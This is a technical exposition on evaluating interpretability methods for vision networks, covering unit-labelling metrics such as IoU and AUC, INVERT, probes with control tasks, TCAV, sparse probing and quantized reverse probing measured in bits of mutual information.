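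Rare concepts also make some measures unreliable through chance alone. Yan and colleagues derived bounds on how far a score measured on n images can be from its value on unlimited data of the same kind. For AUC, with 95% confidence, the error is at most

√( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 f (1 − f) n) )

where f is the share of images with the concept. For sand (f = 0.02), this is 0.10. For a concept in only 10 of the 10,000 images it is 0.43, which covers most of the range between chance and perfect. The bound for IoU depends on how many images are in the union, and for the first sand unit it is 0.09. It grows to about 0.16 for a search through 1,000 concepts, because more of them could score well by luck. In their simulations of a concept present in 0.1% of images, AUC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. More images reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if annotators keep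 missing the same things.

### Labelling units by AUC

Bykov and colleagues developed INVERT, a labelling method based on AUC. It needs labels only for whole images, while Network Dissection needs masks. INVERT averages each unit's activation map into one number per image, computes an AUC for every concept and keeps the concept with the highest AUC. For ImageNet, the team used the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet.

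INVERT also builds compound concepts with AND, OR and NOT, using the same kind of beam search as Mu and Andreas. It combines lists of zeros and ones instead of masks, so it runs much faster.

AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, so INVERT can attach a p-value to each label. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. But these p-values can overstate the evidence for a label, because INVERT reports the best of many candidates. With 1,473 concepts and the usual cut-off of 0.05, about 74 concepts would pass by chance for a unit unrelated to any of them.

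To compare INVERT with Network Dissection, Bykov and colleagues used output units, whose correct names are known because training assigned one class to each. They counted how often each method found the right name:

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Outlining objects | 95.06% | 98.77% |
| FCN | Outlining objects | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Classifying images | 19.2% | 73.2% |
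| GoogLeNet | Classifying images | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | Classifying images | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The large gaps in the last three rows are weak evidence about AUC and IoU in general. A classifier's output is one number for the whole image, so Network Dissection has no activation map to compare with a mask. The ImageNet masks were also only filled-in bounding boxes. On the two networks that do produce maps, INVERT did equally well or slightly better without using masks.

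The label with the highest AUC for a hidden unit is often not the one with the highest IoU. In the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the labels with the highest AUC had an average AUC of 0.90 but an average IoU of only 0.006. The labels with the highest IoU had an average AUC of 0.84 and an average IoU of 0.058. When INVERT, which selects labels by AUC, used formulas of three concepts, its average AUC rose to 0.998 while its average IoU fell to 0.003. This is probably because AND can create very rare concepts. If a formula fits only one image and that image activates the unit most, the AUC is 1.

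One unit in an earlier layer got the label "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC, although its IoU with "ocean" was zero. Ocean pictures were among those that activated it most, which Bykov and colleagues take as evidence against IoU. The disagreement may also come from averaging activations over each picture, since a unit that responds moderately across a whole picture of the ocean can have a high average without any position reaching Network Dissection's threshold.

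Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that AUC favours narrow concepts, and INVERT lets users set a minimum share of images that a concept must cover. For one unit, the best formula without a minimum was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the best formula covered public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and its AUC was 0.82. Whether this unit counts as a detector of large trucks or of vehicles more broadly depends on the minimum chosen.

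### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, covering the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, to find which are reliable. Their framework expresses each evaluation as a formula that compares two lists, one with the unit's activation on every image and one recording which images contain the concept.

The missing-labels test deletes each of a concept's labels with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test gives the label to randomly chosen other images until the concept has about twice as many labels. If the original concept describes the unit well, either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall. To pass, a metric's score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The metric must pass on real image and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

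Applying both changes to the first sand unit gives the scores below. The last column shows the verdict of Oikarinen and colleagues. Correlation means the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Fails extra-labels test |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fails missing-labels test |
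| F1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Passes |
| IoU | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 | Passes |
| AUC | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.599 | Fails missing-labels test |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.19 | Borderline |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.966 | Fails both |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall, and the AUC in this table is what they call "inverse AUC". The usual area under the precision-recall curve is borderline because it failed only for simulated concepts present in half of all images. The version with the roles of unit and concept swapped passed. Cosine similarity also passed, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations left cosine similarity unable to find the right concept, while the other metrics' results did not change.

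Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a simulated perfect unit, deleting half the labels lowers AUC by 0.17 when the concept appears in about half of the images, by 0.026 when it appears in 10%, and by only 0.0025 when it appears in 1%. IoU falls by 0.5 in every case. Most concepts in photographs are rare, and many units activate rarely.

These tests favor the same sensitivity that caused problems earlier. No formula can distinguish incomplete labels from a concept that is too narrow using the two lists alone. If 100 of the 200 sand images are labeled, the scores are the same whether annotators missed the other 100 or the label means "dry sand" and the unit responds to any sand. In both cases, IoU falls and AUC hardly changes. IoU is therefore the better choice when the annotations are thorough, but it can be badly wrong on single-label data.

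Some researchers generate images of a concept and compare a unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs, without checking which photographs also contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues say AUC suits such data because the missing labels hardly affect it, but they advise against relying on it alone.

In a second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct concept they knew and measured how well each metric ranked the correct unit-concept pairs above the wrong ones, across more than a million pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. Most of the units were output units, and the researchers caution that hidden units may behave differently. Image classifiers learn to reproduce their dataset's labels, including the gaps, so missing labels probably do less harm here than they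 would for hidden units. A follow-up, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), acknowledges a related weakness in its own validation, which assumes that ImageNet's labels are correct and unambiguous. To reduce the problem, it used classes that seemed less ambiguous.

### Broader and narrower concepts

Adding labels at random simulates a concept that is too broad, and deleting them at random simulates one that is too narrow. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images has 2,000 images of animals, including 500 of dogs, and 40 of the dog images show border collies. A unit that detects dogs is active on 400 images, of which 380 show a dog, 10 show some other animal, and 10 show no animal. The unit is active on 39 of the 40 border collies.

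| Candidate name | Precision | Recall | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border collie | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Animal | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

As in the earlier "pet" example, precision is highest for the broadest name and recall is highest for the narrowest, "border collie". AUC is also highest for "border collie", for the same reason that INVERT needs a minimum concept size. Of these scores, only IoU is highest for "dog".

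The same problem appears in real networks. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the output units of an ImageNet vision transformer against the 1,000 classes alone, precision and IoU both ranked the correct pairs almost perfectly, at 0.999. They then added broader WordNet categories and units for them. Precision's score dropped to 0.083, while IoU's dropped only to 0.876. The 1,000 classes hardly overlap in ImageNet's labels, so a benchmark limited to them would not have revealed precision's weakness.

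They also repeated the two label tests with real categories instead of random changes, replacing a concept with its smallest parent category or its largest subcategory in WordNet. Scores on the metrics that had passed the earlier tests still fell for over 90% of units.

### Concepts that appear together

Keyboards and desks often appear in the same photograph, though neither label includes the other. Suppose 300 images contain a keyboard, 400 contain a desk and 270 contain both. A unit that detects keyboards is active on 240 images, all with a keyboard and 216 also with a desk. Its IoU is 240 / 300 = 0.80 with "keyboard" and 216 / 424 = 0.51 with "desk". The correct label scores higher, but "desk" still scores far above the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires, even though the unit does not detect desks.

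Precision alone would be a weak guide, because it is 1.00 for "keyboard" and 0.90 for "desk". If desks were in all 240 images where the unit is active, precision would be 1.00 for both. Recall alone can also mislead, because an object that appears almost only beside keyboards, such as a mouse mat, could have higher recall than "keyboard".

Missing labels can change which name a unit gets. If annotators marked every desk but only a random half of the keyboards, the IoU with "keyboard" would fall to 120 / 270 = 0.44, below the 0.51 for "desk", and the unit would get the wrong name. AUC would still be higher for "keyboard", at 0.89 compared with 0.77 for "desk". How thoroughly people annotated each concept can thus matter as much as how the unit responds to it.

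The most direct check is to look at images that contain one object without the other. In the example, 30 images show a keyboard but no desk, and the unit is active on 24 of them. Another 130 show a desk but no keyboard, and the unit is active on none of them, which rules out "desk". This check requires labels for both objects on the same images. With one label per image, researchers cannot identify either group, because a photograph labelled "desk" has no record of whether it also shows a keyboard.

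## Predicting each attribute from the representation

A forward probe can use every coordinate of f(x), so it doesn't need a single unit that matches the concept. It can still confuse things that usually appear together, such as keyboards and desks.

### Training a probe

To test for sand, researchers run every image through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and save the representation from one layer. If the layer outputs a vector for each patch, they often average these into one vector per image. They then fit a logistic regression on some of the images, which turns a linear score into a probability:

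p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f(x) + b))

A score w·f(x) + b of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σₓ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 if the image's label vector includes sand and 0 if not. The sum is large when the probe gives the correct answer a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training images. Finally, researchers score the probe on images they kept out of training.

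This last step is essential because a linear probe with 768 weights and a constant can split up to 769 images into any two groups, unless their representations happen to be arranged in some special way. A probe trained on a few hundred images could therefore fit random labels.

More flexible probes can fit even more, and a powerful enough one could detect sand from the raw pixels. But a simple probe misses concepts that the representation encodes in a more complicated form.

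### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then computed

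selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
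| Linear, untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and over 20 on the control task, which supports using linear probes. But probes with hidden layers did better on a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically (92–94%, compared with 89% for the simplest probe), so a simple rule could not extract some of that information.

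The last row is a second kind of control, an untrained network. The probe on the untrained layers scored only 0.3 points lower than the probe on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone shows little effect of training. The difference in selectivity, however, suggests that the probe on the untrained layers relied more on recognising individual words.

Selectivity is hard to compare between networks because accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the network had random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorising is the best strategy for that task.

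### Wing colour or species?

For images, the closest equivalent of a word is the kind of object. Suppose we have 50 photographs of each of 20 bird species. In each of ten species, 45 of the 50 birds have red wings, and in each of the other ten, only 5 do. Suppose also that one representation encodes only the species and another encodes only wing colour. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe for "red wings" on new photographs, assuming random labels fall evenly across the two groups of species.

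| Labels and test photographs | Encodes only species | Encodes only wing colour |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 90% | 100% |
| A random label for each photograph | 50% | 50% |
| A random label for each species | 100% | 50% |
| Real labels, shuffled within each species | 90% | 82% |
| Real labels, tested on equal numbers of red and other wings in every species | 50% | 100% |
| Real labels, tested on species left out of training | About 50% | 100% |

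The species-only representation contains nothing about wings, yet its probe is right 90% of the time. Its selectivity, measured against random labels for each photograph, is also high, at 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but here it only shows that the probe found some real pattern.

The other controls do expose the problem. With a random label for each species, selectivity is −10 points. Shuffling labels within each species keeps the link between species and colour but breaks the link between a label and the individual bird, and selectivity is then 0. For the colour-only representation it is 18 points. (Of the birds with red wings, 90% belong to species where 90% of the shuffled labels are "red", and 10% to species where 10% are, so the probe is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.)

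*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same kind of shuffle to language models. Its probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states, but a state's position alone partly predicts this. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, with AUC higher by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models.

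Changing the test photographs is the most direct approach, but it requires each bird's wing colour to be labelled individually. If annotators recorded only the typical colour of each species, all birds of a species have the same label, so there is no variation within a species to shuffle or balance. Testing on new species is still possible but is a weaker check, because related species often look alike and share a wing colour.

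### Testing whether the classifier is sensitive to a concept

A probe that passes all of these controls may still detect something the network never uses, as in the shape-counting network described earlier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) combines a probe with a test of the classifier's output, in a method called "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV).

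To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", one collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear probe to separate their representations at some layer. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. It points from the random images towards the striped ones. Let h be the rest of the network, which turns the representation into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity of this score to stripes, for one photograph x, is

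S(x) = lim_(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the representation moves in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Training on any set of images produces a vector, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from 0.5. This check removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras.

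"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested its method, TCAV, in a case where the researchers could work out the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to find out how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

The score counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a perfect 1. Like the probe, it can also respond to attributes that are correlated with the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. When red was equally common among all shapes, it did not. The network classified all 2,374 test images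 with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red. It could still have treated red as extra evidence of a triangle, since only triangles were red in the first set of images.

The choice of layer matters too. In another of their tests, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. The choice of comparison images can also determine whether a probe gives a usable vector. For medical concepts in photographs of skin, probes were only 50–65% accurate when trained against random images, but 60–75% accurate when trained against images that experts had marked as lacking the concept.

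### What current models encode about objects

*Seeing What Tastes Good*, one of the broadest recent probing studies, covers 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes, such as "is green", "is dangerous" and "tastes good". The attributes come from a study in which people listed properties of objects. People left out many properties that applied (they listed teeth for tigers but not for cats), so the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each attribute applied to each kind of object. This raised the number of kinds labelled "tastes good" from 28 to 335. For the ten attributes checked, GPT-4o confirmed 94–100% of what people had listed, but this doesn't measure how many of its additions were wrong.

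They averaged the representations of all the photographs of each kind of object and trained one logistic probe per attribute, testing it on kinds of object left out of training. They also predicted people's ratings of 155 kinds of object on 65 scales, including brightness and pain. A selection of the results:

| Network | Trained on | Attributes: F1 above chance | Ratings: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
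| SigLIP with random weights | Nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Text only | 49.8 | 0.67 |

The study's "selectivity" is a probe's F1 score minus the expected score from guessing according to how common the attribute is. The study did not retrain the probes on random labels, so the figures don't show how much the probes could memorise. The untrained network is a useful control here, and the trained networks score far above it.

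Gemma's results are the most revealing because it is a language model and received only the objects' names in sentences. If it does as well as the best image networks, most of these attributes must be predictable from knowing what the object is. Many of the image probes probably rely on the object's identity too. *Seeing What Tastes Good* makes this point about its title attribute, since a probe can do well on "tastes good" by detecting food. Attributes that mostly belong to one broad category, such as food or animals, also tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.59 for CLIP). These results are good evidence that image networks encode general knowledge about objects, but not that they encode the properties of the particular object in a photograph.

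The study of bananas and other objects with a usual colour, by Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, separates the two more carefully. On greyscale images with evened-out brightness, the accuracy of the colour probe fell by 33 to 40 points for mid-sized versions of five networks:

| Network | Accuracy on grey images | 95% confidence interval |
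|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 37.0–50.7% |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 37.7–47.2% |
| CLIP | 41.5% | 38.4–44.6% |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3% | 35.3–45.4% |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 35.8–44.6% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. To check that the grey images kept no trace of the original colour, Chen and colleagues used photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. After conversion to grey, probes could no longer recover the wrong colour but still predicted the object's usual colour well above the baseline.

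They also found cases where a concept was decodable but hardly affected the output. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, named the typical colour of a grey object correctly only 4.1% of the time, although a probe on its internal representations reached 43.2%. The gap may be partly due to a problem with how PaliGemma answers questions, since Molmo, a similar model, scored 44.5% with its answers and 42.7% with a probe.

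A low probe score doesn't show that information is missing, either. Molmo uses a version of CLIP that Molmo's developers trained further. Probes predicted colour less accurately, and the object much less accurately, from this version than from the original. But probes could again predict both from the part of Molmo that processes language. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra training had probably changed the format of the information without removing it.

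*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) offers some evidence about how well CLIP captures the properties of individual objects in a scene. It uses heat maps of the image areas that contribute to a match with phrases such as "red object" or "rubber object". The maps located the right object best for colour, followed by shape and material, and worst for size and position. This tests how CLIP matches images to text, so a linear probe might give a different order.

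### Allowing only one or five latents

An ordinary probe can use every coordinate of the representation, so it doesn't show whether a small part is dedicated to a concept. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few features, usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) uses sparse probing to evaluate a new way of learning latents.

Their starting point was that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with quite different latents. A standard autoencoder computes all the latents' activations in a single step. Choi and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem for each representation r:

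minimise ½‖r − Wa − c‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

The columns of W are the latents' directions, a holds their activations, and c is a constant vector. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing r, and the second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Because this second penalty also makes the nonzero activations too small, they then re-estimate those activations without it. When they paired latents from different training runs, the directions were 17.6% more similar than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

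Sparse probing was a check that this consistency had not come at the expense of useful latents. For each category, they used 50 training images to find the latents whose average activation differed most between that category and all others, after putting the latents on a common scale. With one latent, its absolute activation served directly as the score. With five, they fitted a logistic regression. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets, for sets of 12,288 latents with roughly 128 active at a time:

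| Method | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE, which allows negative activations | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

For three of these methods, one latent does nearly as well as five. A better choice of five might do better, because the procedure ranks latents separately and can pick five that respond to much the same thing. The exception, iSAE, may score low with one latent partly because the scoring rule takes absolute values, which treats strongly negative and strongly positive activations alike even if they represent different things.

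The bigger limitation is that all six datasets give each image a single category, so a latent that correctly detects a second object counts as wrong, as with the monitor detector described earlier. The new method also tends to split broad concepts. For example, one latent for golden retrievers in a small set corresponded to six latents in a larger set, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. None of the six datasets labels body parts, so a perfect tail detector would look like a poor detector of retrievers.

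### Why the scores do not average well

The 0.57 for MP-SAE on CLIP combines very different results:

| Dataset | Categories | Chance level | MP-SAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 0.003 | 0.49 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 0.010 | 0.56 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 0.021 | 0.62 |
| RAF-DB (facial expressions) | 7 | 0.143 | 0.48 |

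The scores for ImageNet and facial expressions are similar, but the ImageNet score is 450 times the chance level and the facial expression score is just over three times. Each dataset has equal weight in the average, so one facial expression counts as much as 143 ImageNet classes. Weighting every category equally would be just as valid, but it would lower MP-SAE's average from 0.57 to 0.52 and iSAE's from 0.50 to 0.39, nearly doubling the gap between them.

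Laina and colleagues argue that there is no natural way to combine the accuracies of many probes, because a simple average ignores how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Subtracting the chance level helps a little, but tasks with the same chance level can still differ greatly in difficulty. Attributes can also overlap. "Is food", "tastes good" and "tastes sweet" are nearly the same test, so a study that includes all three gives food extra weight.

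An average over single attributes also leaves out combinations, which matter in cases like the coloured shapes described earlier. Researchers could train a separate probe for a combination such as "red apple", but Laina and colleagues point out that most combinations have too few examples.

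## Predicting clusters of representations from all the labels at once

Laina and colleagues train a single reverse probe to predict an image's cluster from its whole label vector, instead of averaging the results of many separate probes. This gives each network a single score, and combinations such as "red apple" can contribute to this score without needing separate probes. They call the method quantized reverse probing, because it quantizes each representation, replacing its D continuous numbers with one whole number, here the number of its cluster.

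### The procedure

1. Run every image x through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and save f(x). Rescale each unit to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Sort the representations into K clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts with K centre points and assigns each representation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its representations, reassigns them, and repeats.
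3. Build a label vector y(x) for each image, with as many kinds of concept as possible.
4. Train a linear classifier, the reverse probe, to predict the cluster number C(x) from y(x).
5. Measure, on images kept out of training, how much the labels reduce the uncertainty about the cluster.

The probe has a list of weights a_k for each cluster k, with one weight per label, and a constant b_k. It turns the scores into probabilities:

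q(k | y) = exp(a_k·y + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(a_j·y + b_j)

The main experiments used ImageNet's training images and 1,000 clusters. The team trained each probe on 64% of the images, used 16% for validation and scored it on the remaining 20%. They repeated the clustering five times for each network and averaged the scores. The method needs no human judges, whereas *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) measured how well people could learn a cluster from examples.

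### Entropy and mutual information

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share p_k of the images is in cluster k, the entropy of the cluster number is

H(C) = −Σₖ p_k log₂ p_k

and its unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 if every image is in the same cluster, and 1 bit if there are two equal clusters, as with a coin toss. With 1,000 clusters it is at most log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, when all of them are the same size.

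Now suppose we know an image's labels. The conditional entropy H(C | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over images. Mutual information is the difference:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

It is 0 if the labels are no help in predicting the cluster, and H(C) if they determine it completely.

Computing H(C | Y) directly would require many images with exactly the same labels, and with over 2,000 labels there are usually too few. The probe provides a substitute, its cross-entropy on the n held-out images:

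L = −(1/n) Σₓ log₂ q(C(x) | y(x))

An image adds 0 bits to the sum if the probe gives its actual cluster a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and 3 bits if it is 1/8. The estimate of the mutual information is H(C) − L.

This estimate is a lower bound, because the cross-entropy is lowest when the probe's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose images with a particular set of labels are split equally between two clusters. A probe that gives each cluster a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit on these images, which is the true uncertainty. If the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its cross-entropy is 1.74 bits. An imperfect probe therefore makes L too high and the estimate too low. The bound holds only in expectation, because L can fall below the true uncertainty by chance on a finite set of images. It also requires images the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe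 could memorise the clusters of training images with unusual labels and make the estimate too high.

Mutual information rises with the number of clusters, so we can compare networks only at the same K. Splitting a cluster in two can't reduce the mutual information, because knowing which of the two smaller clusters an image is in also tells us which original cluster it came from. If we gave each image its own cluster, the cluster number would identify the image and therefore its labels. The mutual information would then be the same for every network that gives no two images identical representations, even one with random weights.

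For convenience, the published scores are normalised to a scale from 0 to 100. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, give the usual definitions of two such scores for comparing groupings U and V. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is

NMI = I(U; V) / M, where M = (H(U) + H(V)) / 2

It has no correction for chance, so it can rise merely because there are more clusters. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes this correction:

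AMI = (I(U; V) − E) / (M − E)

where E is the average mutual information of random groupings. Laina and colleagues describe their NMI and AMI as scores for the probe's predictions. They therefore probably compare each image's actual cluster with the one the probe considers most likely, instead of using the cross-entropy directly.

### The coloured shapes in bits

In the earlier example, a representation has four equal clusters, one each for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The entropy of the cluster number is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

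| Labels available | Clusters still possible | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Shape | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Colour | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shape and colour | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

None of this depends on where the clusters are, whereas a forward probe for colour fails when the two red clusters are at opposite corners of a square. A line that cut off one corner would be right for three of the four clusters, but logistic regression doesn't find it. Its errors are symmetrical, so they balance when the weights are zero, which gives every image a 0.5 probability of being red.

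A linear reverse probe handles this case easily. Let "red" and "square" be the two labels, each 1 or 0. The probe can use these scores:

| Cluster | Score | Score for a red square |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 5·red + 5·square | 10 |
| Red circles | 5·red − 5·square + 5 | 5 |
| Blue squares | −5·red + 5·square + 5 | 5 |
| Blue circles | −5·red − 5·square + 10 | 0 |

The correct cluster gets a probability of 0.987, and the same is true for the other three kinds of image. The cross-entropy is 0.02 bits, so the estimate is 1.98 bits. Larger weights would bring the estimate closer to 2 bits.

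The reverse probe can also fail. Suppose another representation has only two clusters, one with the red squares and blue circles and the other with the red circles and blue squares. The two labels still determine the cluster, so the mutual information is 1 bit. However, a red image is in the first cluster if its shape is a square and in the second if it is a circle, and a weighted sum of the labels can't express that. The best linear probe gives both clusters a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0 bits.

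Adding "red square" as a third label would solve this, since 1 − red − square + 2·(red square) equals 1 for the first cluster and 0 for the second. A cluster of red squares and blue circles also arguably deserves a low score, because people would find it hard to name. Either way, an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the labels and clusters are unrelated.

The clustering can also discard information that a forward probe would find. K-means groups images by their overall distance, so a concept that shifts the representation only slightly may have no effect on the clusters. If every border collie image were in one cluster, whether or not it showed sand, the reverse probe would find no information about sand in those images. A forward probe might still detect the sand perfectly from a small but consistent difference in the representations.

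### Labels from other networks

Network Dissection used Broden, a densely annotated collection with many kinds of label. Laina and colleagues wanted to study ImageNet, because so many self-supervised networks had been trained on it. Nobody had annotated ImageNet's images with scenes, materials and textures, so they labelled the images with other networks, which they call experts.

| Kind of concept | Labels | Source |
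|---|---|---|
| Objects | 600 objects; 91 countable things such as people and bicycles | Networks trained on Open Images and COCO |
| Scenes | 365 scene types; 102 attributes such as "man-made" | Networks trained on Places-365 and SUN Attributes |
| Materials | 91 background categories such as snow and grass; 23 materials | Networks trained on COCO and MINC |
| Textures | 47 textures; 11 colours | A network trained on DTD; a program for colours |
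| Other | Presence of text (1); sentiment (3); photographic style (9) | Text detector, sentiment classifier and CLIP |

There are 1,343 labels in total, or 2,343 with ImageNet's own categories. To label photographic style, CLIP compared each image with sentences such as "a noisy, grainy image" and "a painting", and the best match became the label if it was close enough.

Some of these experts bring back the problem of having one label per image. The networks for scene types, materials and textures each output a single label, so a photograph with several materials gets only one material label from MINC. The texture network also assigns one of 47 textures even if none fits.

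The label vector also leaves out where things are. A photograph of a red apple gets the labels "red" and "apple", but so does a photograph of a green apple on a red tablecloth. The probe can therefore combine the two labels only in the sense that both apply somewhere in the image.

Laina and colleagues expect the experts' mistakes to matter little, because these mistakes are small compared with the noise in the relationship between labels and clusters. Random mistakes lower the score. In the example with four clusters, if the colour label were wrong for a random 10% of images, the mutual information would fall from 2 bits to 1.53.

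Systematic mistakes in the labels can make them predict the clusters better. The experts that supply the labels are image networks too, and they may confuse the same things as the network under study. Suppose an expert labels grey ponds as roads, and the network under study puts grey ponds and roads in the same cluster. The wrong label then predicts the cluster better than the right one would. La Rosa and Gilpin's automatic masks raised a similar problem for single units. Laina and colleagues found the sentiment labels somewhat unreliable, but these labels hardly affected the results.

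### Scores for networks from 2020 and 2021

Most of the networks that Laina and colleagues compared were self-supervised models from 2020 and 2021, trained on ImageNet. Contrastive networks such as MoCo-v3 learn to give similar representations to two altered versions of one photograph and different representations to different photographs. DINO and BYOL learn only to give the two versions similar representations. SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and SeLa-v2 sort images into clusters during training. OBoW learns to predict which of a set of small visual patterns, called visual words, appear in an image.

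The table compares the usual linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with the scores from reverse probing. Where the team tested several training lengths, the table shows results for the longest.

| Network | Linear-probe accuracy | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
| DINO | 75.3% | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2% | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 | 64.5 |
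| BYOL | 74.4% | 70.5 | 63.1 |
| OBoW | 73.8% | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8% | 70.0 | 63.4 |
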